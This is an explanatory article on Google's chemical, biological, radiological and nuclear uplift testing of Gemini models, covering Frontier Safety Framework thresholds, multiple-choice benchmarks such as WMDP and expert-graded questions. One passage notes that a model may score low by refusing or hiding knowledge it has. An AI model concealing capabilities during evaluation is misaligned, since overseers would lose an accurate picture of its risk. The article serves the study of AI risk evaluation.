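# Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift tests reported for Google's Gemini models

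## Uplift and the threshold Google tests for

Gemini is Google's family of large AI models. Before Google releases a new one, it tests whether the model could help someone build or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, and it publishes the results. The tests concern uplift, which is the increase in a person's chance of success, or the saving in time or cost, from using the model compared with not using it. They range from multiple-choice exams to mock attacks that specialists work through with the model. Google uses the results to judge whether the model has reached, or will soon reach, a level of danger that it described beforehand in a policy called the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF).

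Other companies run similar tests. Anthropic, which develops the rival Claude models, noted in a post on biological risk that every safety framework from a leading AI laboratory mentions that risk in some form, and it placed the subject among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios". Developers cannot wait for such events to happen and then count them, so they infer the risk from tests of the model, and much of the difficulty lies in making that inference.

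Google publishes its results in several kinds of document. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes a technical report as similar to an academic paper, covering a model's capabilities, limits and benchmark scores, and a model card as a short sheet of essential facts. An FSF report, such as Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, covers the tests under the FSF. A safety and security report covers more, including safeguards and the risk of losing control of a model. One example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), is 217 pages long, compared with 14 for the same model's card, according to the blogger Zvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, refers readers to the safety reports for full results and to the model cards for summaries.

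### Uplift as a difference

Testing a model by itself only partly shows its uplift, which also depends on how well people do without it. As a harmless example, suppose 30 of 100 beginners can repair a mechanical watch with a search engine, and 36 of 100 similar beginners can when they also have a chatbot. The uplift is 6 percentage points. The chatbot might score 95% on a watchmaker's written exam and still give only 6 points of uplift, because hobby forums already contain most of what it tells people. A weaker chatbot could give more uplift in a trade whose manuals aren't online.

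The first group's result is the web baseline, which is what the same person could achieve with internet search and no generative AI (software that writes text or makes images on request). The person must be the same because uplift can vary with skill. The chatbot may not help a trained watchmaker, who already knows its answers, or a small child, who cannot hold the screwdriver steady. People between these extremes may well gain the most, so a figure for uplift means little unless the reader knows who was tested.

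In version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a footnote to the CBRN threshold sets the comparison as "not using generative AI systems", and version 3.1 (2026) likewise uses "a baseline without generative AI". The baseline therefore excludes earlier chatbots. If one Gemini model adds 5 points over search and its successor adds 6, the successor's uplift is 6, not 1. For one of its cyber thresholds, version 2.0 instead used a baseline of "2024 AI technology and tooling", so only improvement since 2024 counted. The CBRN rule is stricter for Google because it counts everything generative AI has added. A baseline without generative AI is also getting harder to reproduce in a test, because search engines now show AI-written summaries above their links.

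### Knowledge, materials, skill and intent

A person who wants to cause mass harm needs knowledge, materials, equipment, somewhere to work, the skill to carry out the work, and motivation that lasts long enough. A chatbot can help most with knowledge, because so much of it is text. It can give advice about materials but cannot supply them, and sellers, regulators and police still restrict access to them.

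Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. Baking is similar, in that someone can read every book on bread and still produce a flat loaf, because no book conveys how the dough should feel. A model may help with part of this, for instance by looking at a photograph of the loaf and suggesting what went wrong, but only trials with people can show how much it helps. Many people have the training to do great harm and almost none of them wish to, but a test of what a model can do doesn't measure how many people intend harm.

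In version 1.0 of the FSF, Google DeepMind (2024) argued that many biological threats are out of reach for non-experts because they don't know which ones are dangerous or how people obtain and misuse them. A language model that closed those gaps could leave society much more exposed. Lack of knowledge is only one barrier, however, and how much removing it matters depends on the others, because failure at any one of them stops an attempt.

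In a hypothetical case, a person has a 20% chance of getting the knowledge, a 50% chance of getting the materials and a 10% chance of having the skill. If the three are independent (they are not quite, as skilled people usually have the knowledge too), the attempt has a 1% chance of success. A model that raises the chance of getting the knowledge to 40% doubles the chance of success to 2%. If the chance of having the skill were 1% instead of 10%, the same model would raise the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, which is still a doubling, but a gain of only 0.1 percentage points instead of 1.

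### Critical Capability Levels and alert thresholds

The FSF is based on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which are capability levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to do so. The CBRN tests are meant to detect whether a model has reached the CCL called CBRN Uplift Level 1.

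Because the definition concerns a model without safeguards, refusals and filters do not keep a model below a CCL. They affect what Google may do with the model once it reaches one. A CCL describes what could happen if people had the model, not a score on an exam, so Google has to infer from exams, expert judgement and other evidence whether a model has reached it.

Google tests its models at intervals, so a model line could pass a CCL between rounds. Google therefore sets alert thresholds a little below the CCL, and reaching one prompts a closer look. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that Google tested every three months, that scores on some exam had been rising by 10 points a round, and that its experts thought a model scoring 80 might well be at the CCL. An alert threshold of 70 would give one round of warning. If progress sped up to 20 points a round, Google would have to lower the threshold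 to 60 or test more often, and the FSF provides for both.

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind called the alert threshold a "pass" condition, and aimed to test whenever effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) had grown sixfold and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. By version 3.1, an alert threshold could draw on expert assessments and other information as well as test results. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the CCL is and draws up a response plan, which will usually centre on safeguards. If Google judges the risk acceptable and the CCL still distant, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. This is sensible where an old test has become too easy, but it also means that an alert commits Google to little beyond assessing the model more closely.

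### The wording in four versions

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024, with two biological thresholds, one for amateurs and one for experts. Version 2.0 followed in February 2025, version 3.0 (Google, 2025) in September 2025, and version 3.1 in April 2026. "Dual-use" in the table means having both peaceful and harmful uses. A reference scenario is a specified path to harm, with an actor, resources and stages.

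| Version | Who gets the help | What the help is | What has to result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, amateur level | "a non-expert" | significant help in developing "known biothreats" | a possible rise in "ability to cause severe harm compared to other means" |
| 1.0, expert level | an expert, "PhD or above" | significant help in developing "novel biothreats" | a possible "incident of high severity" |
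| 2.0 | "a low-resourced actor" | significant help with "dual-use scientific protocols" | "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" |
| 3.0 | "low to medium resourced actors" | "uplift in reference scenarios" | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| 3.1, CCL | as in 3.0 | as in 3.0 | as in 3.0 |
| 3.1, tracked level | as in 3.0 | as in 3.0 | "material risk of CBRN attacks that could result in significant but not severe harm" |

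Version 1.0 covered only biology, though Google DeepMind already ran tests for the chemical, radiological and nuclear domains and listed them as candidates for inclusion. Version 2.0 added these domains, which made it easier to trigger in one respect, because help with a chemical weapon could now bring a model to the threshold.

In another respect the threshold became harder to reach, because version 2.0 dropped the level for experts. In 2024, a model could have reached a threshold solely by helping a PhD biologist develop a new threat. Under 2.0, that model counts only if the biologist is low-resourced and becomes substantially more able to kill many people. A lone scientist on a small budget is "low-resourced" but not "non-expert", because the first term refers to means and the second to training. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares the wording of 1.0 with that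 of competitors' policies. Anthropic's threshold at the time concerned people with basic technical backgrounds, while OpenAI's "high" level could be met by helping an expert create a novel threat or by helping someone with basic training. Google moved closer to Anthropic's position by dropping the expert level.

The remaining edits in version 2.0 move the threshold in both directions. Help with a scientific protocol is a lower bar than help with a weapon, and testers can examine it with ordinary laboratory material. "Mass casualty event" is a higher bar than "severe harm", or at least a more definite one. Both versions define the threshold by ability, and a model can raise an actor's ability to do something that no such actor will ever try. Google acknowledged in version 2.0 that its levels were conservative and that it was "not clear to what extent CCLs might translate to harm" outside the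 tests.

### What "expected harm" brings in

Version 3.0 changed the thing that has to go up. Expected harm is an average over everything that might happen, with each outcome weighted by its likelihood. Google gives no formula for it in the FSF. The one below is an illustration and not Google's own:

additional expected harm = the sum, over all scenarios, of attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance of success with the web baseline) × damage per success

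In a single scenario with 10 attempts and 10,000 casualties per success, raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% adds 10 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1,000 expected casualties.

The figure of 1,000 people harmed is an average, and it is high because a successful attack, though unlikely, would harm so many people. If the ten attempts are independent, the model raises the chance that at least one succeeds from about 10% to about 18%, so all ten will most likely fail with or without the model. Because the average depends on a rare outcome, a few years without a successful attack would be weak evidence that the estimate was too high.

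Tests of a model help estimate the bracketed term in the middle of the formula, and often only a single barrier within it. Estimates of the number of attempts have to come from history, intelligence work and judgement about intent, and estimates of the damage have to come from modelling the attack itself. If experts disagree about whether to expect 1 attempt or 10, their results will differ by a factor of ten even with identical test scores.

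The ordinary definition of uplift includes savings in time, but the formula for additional expected harm does not. Suppose a model cuts a project from twelve months to six. If the same ten people make one attempt each and succeed as often as before, the additional expected harm is zero. The time saved adds expected harm only if it changes something in the formula, such as the number of attempts. In that case, the totals have to be compared. If each person uses the spare six months for a second attempt, 20 attempts at 1% give 2,000 expected casualties, compared with 1,000 from 10 attempts. Doubling the chance of success produced the same increase. A shorter project might also succeed more often because fewer people give up. But these are claims about how attackers behave, and they need a separate argument beyond a measurement of the time saved.

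With the formula in hand, it is easier to see what version 3.0 did to the threshold. Some changes make it easier to reach. Medium-resourced actors now count, and for some of them knowledge may be the last piece missing. The words "significantly" and "substantial" have gone, so that a small gain can suffice if the damage is large enough: a rise from 1% to 1.2%, with 10 attempts and 100,000 casualties per success, comes to 2,000 additional expected casualties. (In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google looks for scenarios of "meaningful uplift", which brings a qualifier back in.)

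Other changes make the threshold harder to reach. A model that makes a very rare kind of attacker five times as capable could have met the wording of 2.0 but might fall short under 3.0, because so few such attacks are attempted. The uplift also has to occur in a reference scenario, so a route to harm doesn't count until Google's threat modellers have written it up, and the FSF does not set out the scenarios for others to check. The phrase "severe scale" replaced "mass casualty event" with no number attached, which gives Google more room to decide either way whether a model meets the threshold.

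*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes outcome-based thresholds from risk thresholds. An outcome-based threshold is defined by a threat scenario and what the AI contributes to it. A risk threshold is a quantified level of unacceptable risk, based on the likelihood and severity of the harm. According to the Forum, outcome-based thresholds are difficult to use because comprehensive and realistic scenarios are hard to define and evaluate, and risk thresholds are difficult because estimates of future risks are uncertain. Version 3.0 uses scenarios from the first type and expected harm from the second, but doesn't set the number a risk threshold requires. It seems to have both problems.

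In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented the new definitions as sharper, picking out "the critical threats that warrant the most rigorous governance". That suggests a narrower target, and the change has probably made it harder to declare the level reached on test results alone. Under version 2.0, strong evidence of practical help to a low-resourced actor was most of what was needed. Under 3.0, declaring the level reached also requires an argument about attempts and damage. So does ruling it out, unless the tests show almost no uplift.

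### The tracked level in version 3.1

Version 3.1 kept the wording of the CCL and added a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL). The TCL uses the same actors and reference scenarios as the CCL, but the harm need only be "significant". Under version 3.0, a model that had not reached a CCL was considered acceptable for further development and deployment as far as severe risk was concerned, and no CBRN threshold covered models that could help with smaller attacks but not with the worst ones. According to the April 2026 update to the post by Flynn and colleagues, the purpose of the TCL is to spot "potential less extreme risks sooner".

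The TCL and the alert threshold both sit below the CCL, but they serve different purposes. When a model crosses an alert threshold, the CCL may be near, and Google should look harder before the next model arrives. A model at the TCL is already dangerous, though less so than one at the CCL, and Google has to deal with that danger even if the CCL is a long way off. A member of the research group GovAI drew this distinction in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and welcomed the new TCL as good practice, but objected that Google does not explain what separates significant harm from severe harm in practice.

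The objection seems right. If the 10 attempts and the rise from 1% to 2% stay the same but the damage falls to 100 casualties per success, the additional expected harm is 10 casualties. Nobody outside Google can tell from the FSF whether that harm falls under the TCL, or how much greater the damage would have to be to fall under the CCL. The two definitions also differ in a second way, which the GovAI post doesn't mention. The CCL requires additional expected harm, whereas the TCL requires a "material risk" of attacks, which puts more weight on likelihood but also has no figure attached.

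A model at either level needs safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk, and Google's internal governance must accept that risk before the model is released to outside users. Small releases to trusted testers can be exempt from parts of this process. At the CCL, the assessment must also include a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, open to scrutiny, that the severe risk has been reduced to an acceptable level. The thresholds compare a model with a world that has no generative AI, but when deciding whether to release a model, Google may also consider what other companies' public models can do and how well their safeguards work. If a competitor's model already gives the same help with weaker protection, a Gemini model with that capability has still reached the CCL, but Google could conclude that releasing it adds little to the danger.

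## Multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge and laboratory reasoning

Multiple-choice questions (MCQs) produce the simplest scores in Google's CBRN testing. A program asks the model a fixed set of questions and counts the right answers, so Google can rerun the test on each new model without paying an expert to mark the answers. Most of the company's published biological testing took this form in mid-2025. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that benchmarks (standard question sets that a computer can mark) made up around 80% of Google DeepMind's biological risk evaluations, compared with about 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's.

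Google reports results on three benchmarks that other organisations built. They cover practical virology, everyday laboratory biology, and hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry.

### The virology test

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Google's 2025 reports on the Gemini 2.5 models use an earlier version, called VMQA. The questions are about troubleshooting complicated virology procedures, and many combine text with an image. SecureBio wanted practical questions whose answers people couldn't find on the internet, and many of the questions draw on tacit knowledge.

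The same questions come in three formats. The test-taker can choose the single correct option, select every correct statement from a list ("multiple-response"), or write a free answer that is marked against a rubric. SecureBio recommends multiple-response and used it to test human experts. According to Ho and Berg, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%.

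The marking could explain a good part of the experts' low average of 22.1% on questions about their own field. Suppose a question lists five statements and an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. The expert will get all five right only about 22% of the time (0.74⁵). Someone who judges each statement correctly 85% of the time will get all five right 44% of the time. On these invented assumptions, o3 would have doubled the experts' score by being 11 percentage points more accurate on single statements. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would score about 3%.

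Google ran the virology test in its single-choice format for the Gemini 2.5 models. Their scores can't be compared with the experts' 22.1%, which was measured under harsher marking. If each single-choice question had four options, a model could average 25% by guessing.

### LAB-Bench

FutureHouse, an organisation that develops AI for scientific research, built the Language Agent Biology Benchmark (LAB-Bench) to test whether AI systems could be useful assistants to biologists. Google reports results on three of its subsets. In ProtocolQA, the model has to find a mistake that the question writers put into a published laboratory procedure. SeqQA covers work with biological sequences such as DNA, and Cloning Scenarios covers molecular cloning, the routine work of joining and copying pieces of DNA.

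A model that does well on LAB-Bench would be useful in an ordinary university laboratory. Ho and Berg point out that FutureHouse did not design the benchmark to measure risky abilities, and they think its questions are more artificial and less challenging than SecureBio's. They single out ProtocolQA because its planted mistakes may not resemble those people make in the lab, and because an attacker could look up the correct procedure in the published original.

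### WMDP

The third benchmark is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). A consortium of academics and technical consultants, including SecureBio staff, wrote it at a cost of more than $200,000. It has 4,157 questions, of which 1,520 concern biology, 412 chemistry and 2,225 cybersecurity (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). The versions Ho and Berg plotted are slightly smaller, with 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions. Every question has four options, so random guessing averages 25%.

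A public exam on how to make weapons would itself help people make them, so the question writers asked about knowledge that precedes, is closely related to, or forms a component of the dangerous information. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and further experts checked the biology and chemistry sets for sensitive content.

This approach works only if scores on the published questions track knowledge of the dangerous ones. To check this, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions that they had removed during writing as too sensitive. They tested two open models on both sets, before and after applying a technique meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Each time, each model scored about the same on the published questions as on the withheld ones. That is decent evidence that the published questions can stand in for the withheld ones, though it comes from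 only two models and the withheld questions were also multiple-choice. The comparison doesn't show whether people with access to a model could use its knowledge.

None of the three benchmarks covers radiological or nuclear weapons, and only WMDP covers chemistry. Google describes the three as examples, so it may run other question sets that it doesn't publish. *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first generation of models, described wider testing, with more than 360 closed-ended questions on chemical hazards and multiple-choice tests for the biological, radiological and nuclear domains.

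### How Google arrives at a score

A language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and it may favour an option because of its position in the list. Suppose a model with no knowledge of baking always picks the first option in a four-option, 100-question baking quiz. If the right answer comes first in 40 of the questions, the model will score 40%, which looks like some knowledge of baking. If the examiner shuffles the options and runs the quiz many times, the average score will fall towards the 25% expected from guessing.

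For Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Deep Think, Google shuffled the answer options over 100 runs of each benchmark and reported the mean solve rate, which is the average share of questions the model answered correctly. For Gemini 3 Pro, it reported the overall proportion of correct answers, and the number of repeats varied between models and benchmarks because of limits in the test set-up.

Even after averaging, a score includes some correct guesses. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest at random, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 70% then corresponds to knowing 60% of the answers.

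Repeating a test makes the score more stable, but it can't make up for having few questions. The questions are a sample from a much larger field, and a different sample would have given a different score. With N questions and r repeats, the standard error (the typical size of the error from chance) is

standard error = √( B/N + W/(N × r) )

Here W measures how much the model's answers to the same question vary, and B measures how much its chance of being right varies between questions. Repeating each question more times shrinks only the W term.

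If a model always gets the same 50 questions right on a 100-question test, W is 0 and B is 0.25, so the standard error is √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points. It stays at 5 points even after a thousand runs, because every run gives the same result. If the model instead has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 10% chance on the other half, the standard error starts at 5 points and falls to about 4 after 100 runs. Getting below 4 points requires more questions, however many times the test is run. WMDP has enough questions that, at 85% accuracy, the standard error is at most 1.8 points with 408 questions and 1.0 with 1,273.

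Treating 100 runs of 100 questions as 10,000 separate answers makes the results look more precise than they are. The standard error appears to be half a point, so a 2-point gain from one model to the next looks well established, though it could come from two of the 100 questions. Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of the luck, since both face the same easy and hard ones. Google calls some of the differences between its models statistically significant, but does not explain in its account of the results how it worked that out. Even a real gain on these particular questions can be weak evidence of a gain across the wider field.

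### The Gemini results

Google concluded from its first round of tests, which also included expert-graded answers, that the 2023 models were unlikely to provide CBRN information that would lead to catastrophic harm. By mid-2025 it was using the three outside benchmarks. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) shows the scores in a bar chart and reports in one sentence that they had generally been rising from model to model and that 2.5 Pro scored "statistically higher" than the best earlier model on every benchmark.

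Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which explores several hypotheses at once before answering, came out in August 2025. Google reported that it also scored higher than the best earlier model on every benchmark, but this time did not use the word "statistically". Deep Think was the first Gemini model to reach the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1. Google said it based this judgment mostly on red-teaming by experts and the model's general capabilities, rather than on the benchmark scores.

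Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, ended a run of gains across all the tests. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the model improved significantly on LAB-Bench, with a notable gain over Deep Think on Cloning Scenarios, but showed no statistically significant change on the virology test. The report charts three outside benchmarks but discusses only these two.

Gemini may have improved at general biology without improving at virology, since planning routine DNA work and diagnosing a failed virology procedure are different skills. But a small improvement in virology is also possible, even though the result wasn't significant. If two models each take a 100-question test, a true gain of 3 points could easily go unnoticed. Google would probably have noticed a 20-point gain by Gemini 3 Pro on the virology test, so a large improvement is unlikely.

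When Google explained why Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CCL, it cited the red-teaming, the open-ended questions, an outside laboratory trial and other external testing as showing no evidence of enough uplift. It did not cite the multiple-choice results, which is consistent with its view of what MCQs are useful for.

### What a score is evidence of

Google assumes that the information in these questions is "necessary, but not sufficient" for helping someone cause severe harm. Li and colleagues assume the same about WMDP. They think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine that knowledge into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires.

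People often shorten this to the claim that only a low score is informative. Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a probability given new evidence, shows when that claim is true.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of the models Google might test are dangerous, meaning they would give an attacker real uplift. Suppose also that 98% of dangerous models score high, because they need the knowledge to be dangerous, and that 20% of harmless models score high too. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and 98 of those score high. Of the 900 harmless models, 180 score high. So 98 of the 278 high-scoring models, or 35%, are dangerous. Only 2 of the 722 low-scoring models, or 0.3%, are dangerous.

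The shortened version of the premise is wrong for a test like this one, because a high score is informative as well as a low one. A low score is more useful, since it nearly rules out danger. But a high score raises the probability of danger from 10% to 35%, and a company should act if it learns that its new model has about a one-in-three chance of being dangerous.

It becomes nearly right when harmless models start to score high as well:

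| Harmless models that score high | Chance of danger after a high score | Chance of danger after a low score | Models that score low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 0.3% | 72% |
| 50% | 18% | 0.4% | 45% |
| 90% | 11% | 2.2% | 9% |

In the bottom row, a high score raises the probability that the model is dangerous only from 10% to 11%, so Google would learn very little from it. The increase depends on how much more likely a dangerous model is to score high than a harmless one. If 98% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones score high, a dangerous model is 4.9 times as likely to do so, but if 90% of harmless ones score high, it is only 1.09 times as likely.

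Three benchmarks provide less evidence than three independent tests would, because a model that is generally better at science will tend to do better on all of them. If three independent tests each had the ratio of 4.9, high scores on all three would raise the probability of danger from 10% to 93%. In the extreme case where any model that passes one test passes the others, the second and third tests add nothing, and the probability stays at the 35% reached after the first.

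### Is the knowledge really necessary?

A low score is reassuring only if the 98% figure is right, and there are a few reasons to doubt it. A model with a search tool can look up facts that it doesn't remember. An attacker may already know the chemistry and want help with something the questions don't cover, such as planning. And a model could be poor at finding planted mistakes in published procedures, as in ProtocolQA, and still be useful to someone who had the correct version.

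If only 70% of dangerous models scored high, along with 20% of harmless ones, 30 of the 750 low scorers would be dangerous. A model with a low score would then have a 4% chance of being dangerous, instead of 0.3%. That is still well below the 10% chance before testing, so the test would remain worth running, but a company could no longer rule out danger from a low score alone.

An average can also hide a strong area. A model that scores 50% on a broad test might know half of every topic, or everything about half the topics and nothing about the rest. An attacker needs only one route, so a model of the second kind could be more dangerous. Broad tests still have an advantage over narrow ones. Li and colleagues complain that developers' private tests each cover a few specific routes to harm, so a model can do badly on all of them and still help with a route that nobody tested.

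A model may also score low because it refuses to answer or doesn't show knowledge it has. Li and colleagues checked for this after trying to remove hazardous knowledge from Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Its biology score fell from 76.3% to 30.9%, near the level of guessing. They then trained a simple program to predict the right answers from the model's internal activity, and it did only slightly better than chance. Together, these results are stronger evidence than the low score alone that the knowledge was gone, at least in a form this method could find.

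Ho and Berg found that none of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had given clear risk thresholds for individual evaluations. The Bayes example divides scores into high and low, but an outsider looking at Google's charts has to decide which scores count as low.

### Saturation

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. The bottom row of the table corresponds to saturation. A low score would still be informative, but only 9% of models would get one, and a frontier company would hardly ever see one from a new model.

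WMDP scores were high from the start. Li and colleagues tested Yi-34B, which scored 76.3%, and Zephyr-7B, a model with only 7 billion parameters, which scored 65.5% in biology. Corrected for guessing, Zephyr-7B's score is equivalent to answering more than half of the questions without guessing. Few people would call Zephyr-7B a serious aid to a weapons programme. Since small open models could score this well in early 2024, a high WMDP score from a much larger model a year or two later was to be expected whether or not the model was dangerous.

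By June 2025, Ho and Berg judged that two of the three benchmarks, WMDP and LAB-Bench, were largely saturated. They plotted scores over time on these and other biology tests, taking some of the WMDP scores from Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). AI systems mostly scored below the human experts in early 2023, but two years later they scored clearly above them and close to perfect on most of the tests.

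Ho and Berg made an exception for the virology test, which Anthropic had called saturated because a model had outscored the human experts. They thought Anthropic was probably mistaken, since the best score at the time, o3's 43.8%, left plenty of room for improvement. They are right about that, and a test can still separate models that outscore the best human, as chess ratings do. It is harder to say whether the virology test can still separate dangerous models from harmless ones, because that depends on how harmless models score, and there is no agreed list of harmless models.

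High scores everywhere may also reflect a real increase in danger. Ho and Berg allow that the benchmarks might be informative after all, and that some amateurs were only then becoming able to develop biological weapons with AI help. In the example, the share of dangerous models might have risen well above 10%. A saturated test can't detect that increase, because it gives the same result either way. The starting figure has to come from another source, and once a test has saturated, the final probability depends almost entirely on it.

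The obvious remedy is a harder test, but harder tests are expensive. *Gemini 2.5* says that each new AI benchmark can take longer and cost more to create than the last, because fewer people are expert enough to write it. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a general test of expert knowledge, paid up to $5,000 for each question they accepted, while WMDP cost roughly $50 a question. Harder biosecurity questions may also come closer to information that nobody should publish.

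WMDP's questions are also public, so later models may have been trained on them. If so, a high score could partly reflect memorization of the test, which would inflate the scores of dangerous and harmless models alike.

### Epoch AI's criticism and the replies

Ho and Berg mainly object that benchmarks almost always leave out real-world complexity. They liken many WMDP questions to a science quiz and find LAB-Bench too general and artificial. They consider the virology test substantially more informative than either because it covers practical know-how. They are still sceptical of inferring uplift from any such test. A written exam can't show whether someone has the manual skill for the work or could get into a suitable laboratory without attracting attention.

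*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) similarly calls for assessments that have clear controls and closely resemble real conditions. Multiple-choice tests don't resemble real conditions, and they have no control group that takes the test without the model. The human experts' score can't replace the web baseline, because the attacker Google has in mind is usually not an expert virologist.

SecureBio's experts averaged 22.1% on the virology test with internet access, so the answers can't have been easy to find. A model that beats them under the same marking can offer something that a search engine did not readily provide, at least to a person who can frame the question and recognise a good answer. The test is therefore much less open to a common objection, reported in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, that biology exams only measure how well AI systems repeat things anyone could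 have googled. That objection has some force against WMDP, because its writers deliberately kept to material they thought safe to publish. Researchers have also given the virology test to novices who had a model to help them, which comes closer to measuring uplift.

Offering options doesn't always make a question easier, and the difficulty depends a good deal on the marking. Ho and Berg note that in the virology results, models do worse when they have to pick out every correct statement than when they write a free answer. This complicates another objection to multiple choice, that it is too easy because nobody in a laboratory is handed four options with the right one among them.

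SecureBio has defended benchmarks against the argument that only laboratory studies count as evidence. Its paper *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* agrees that a study comparing people with and without AI would be the strongest evidence, but gives model evaluations a specific and important role of their own. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio speaker adds that each test should measure one specific capability. On this view, faulting the virology test for ignoring access to equipment is as unfair as faulting an eye test for ignoring a driver's reflexes.

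The defence is a good one for a test that models can still fail. It is weak for WMDP, because an up-to-date model's high score was predictable and should change hardly anyone's opinion. Ho and Berg themselves give a better argument for keeping even old benchmarks in the reports. Benchmarks are the only evaluations that allow easy numerical comparisons over time and between companies, and outsiders can read sample questions and judge what the scores mean. A sudden drop on WMDP would also be worth investigating, since it might mean that something had gone wrong with the test.

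Ho and Berg think the existing evaluations don't provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but can no longer rule it out either. They therefore considered Anthropic largely justified in strengthening its safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although Anthropic had not shown that the model was dangerous.

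## Open-ended questions graded by experts

An open-ended question (OEQ) requires the model to write its own answer rather than choose from a list, and a specialist in the field judges that answer. The specialist can see where an answer goes wrong or leaves something out, which a multiple-choice score doesn't show.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did noticeably better on multiple-choice tests than on open-ended questions graded by experts. Google had compared the model's multiple-choice scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added human experts' scores. The model beat the experts on three of the six question sets and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had been marked more harshly on the virology test. Specialists who read the model's written answers found that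 it could not reliably get a user through the hardest steps towards a weapon.

### How the test works

Domain experts lead the assessment, though Google doesn't say who writes the questions. Each question covers one short step of a longer route to harm. Some test plain knowledge, some are adversarial, and some concern dual-use science. They range from questions a non-expert might ask to questions only someone with a PhD and many years of experience could answer. The attacker, the equipment and the intended harm also vary between questions.

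For Gemini 3 Pro, Google used both single questions and "static multi-turn" ones, which appear to be fixed series of questions that don't change in response to the answers. Asking every model the same questions lets Google compare models fairly. But a real user would ask about anything missing from an answer, so the test may understate how much detail a persistent user could get. Expert red-teaming, in which specialists choose their own follow-up questions, partly makes up for this.

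In its 2025 Gemini 2.5 reports, Google listed accuracy, completeness and actionability (whether someone could act on the answer) as examples of what the experts judge. For Gemini 3 Pro, it also reported on novelty, meaning whether the answer adds anything to what is already on the web.

In *Gemini*, Google reported testing its first Gemini models with 50 adversarial questions in each of the biological, radiological and nuclear domains. Experts rated each response by answering set questions about it, such as how actionable it would be for a non-expert. Google did not say how many questions it used for 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Deep Think or 3 Pro, or how many experts graded the responses for any of these models.

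Fifty questions is a small sample. If experts judged none of 50 answers actionable, the true share of actionable answers could still be as high as 6% (at 95% confidence), even if the questions were drawn at random from everything an attacker might ask. Questions written by experts aren't a random sample. They may find a model's dangerous answers more often than random questions would, or they may all miss the same topic.

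### The gap in chemistry

In 2023, Google tested chemistry only with closed-ended questions, which no human graded. It still had no expert-graded chemistry questions of its own when it tested 2.5 Pro and Deep Think in mid-2025. Google noted in the Deep Think card that its outside testers covered the subject. The CBRN threshold already included chemical weapons by then, so Google was judging models against it with less of its own evidence on chemistry than on the other domains.

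Google had probably added open-ended chemistry questions by November 2025. Its Gemini 3 Pro report no longer mentioned the exception and described the open-ended results as covering "all domains". Google's red-teaming of the same model also covered all four domains. But Google did not explicitly say that it had added the chemistry questions.

### Findings from 1.5 Pro to 3 Pro

Google asked successive models the same questions, which let its experts compare the answers. *Gemini 2.5* reports that capability generally rose from 1.5 Pro through 2.0 to 2.5 Pro. The newest model often gave detailed and accurate answers, and in some domains a few were precise enough that someone might act on them. It also combined scattered procedures and filled in gaps, which Google considered a small uplift over searching the web. But it did not "consistently or completely" get a user through the key bottlenecks,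 the steps that are both complex and crucial to an attack.

Google added that many of the ideas in 2.5 Pro's answers were already available from 2.0, sometimes with a single prompt. This is reassuring only if 2.0 was itself well below the threshold, because help that 2.0 already gave still counts towards 2.5 Pro's uplift.

Deep Think's answers to the same questions were often more detailed than those of earlier models, and sometimes more accurate or more practically realistic. Google again concluded that the model did not consistently or completely get a user through all the key bottlenecks.

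How reassuring this is depends on which word applies. If a model never gives a complete answer to some step, asking again won't help. If it gives one in a fifth of its attempts, a user who asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The user then has to work out which of the ten answers is right. A beginner could test ten cake recipes by baking them all, but when each attempt takes months or uses up scarce materials, a beginner who can't tell good answers from bad has gained much less.

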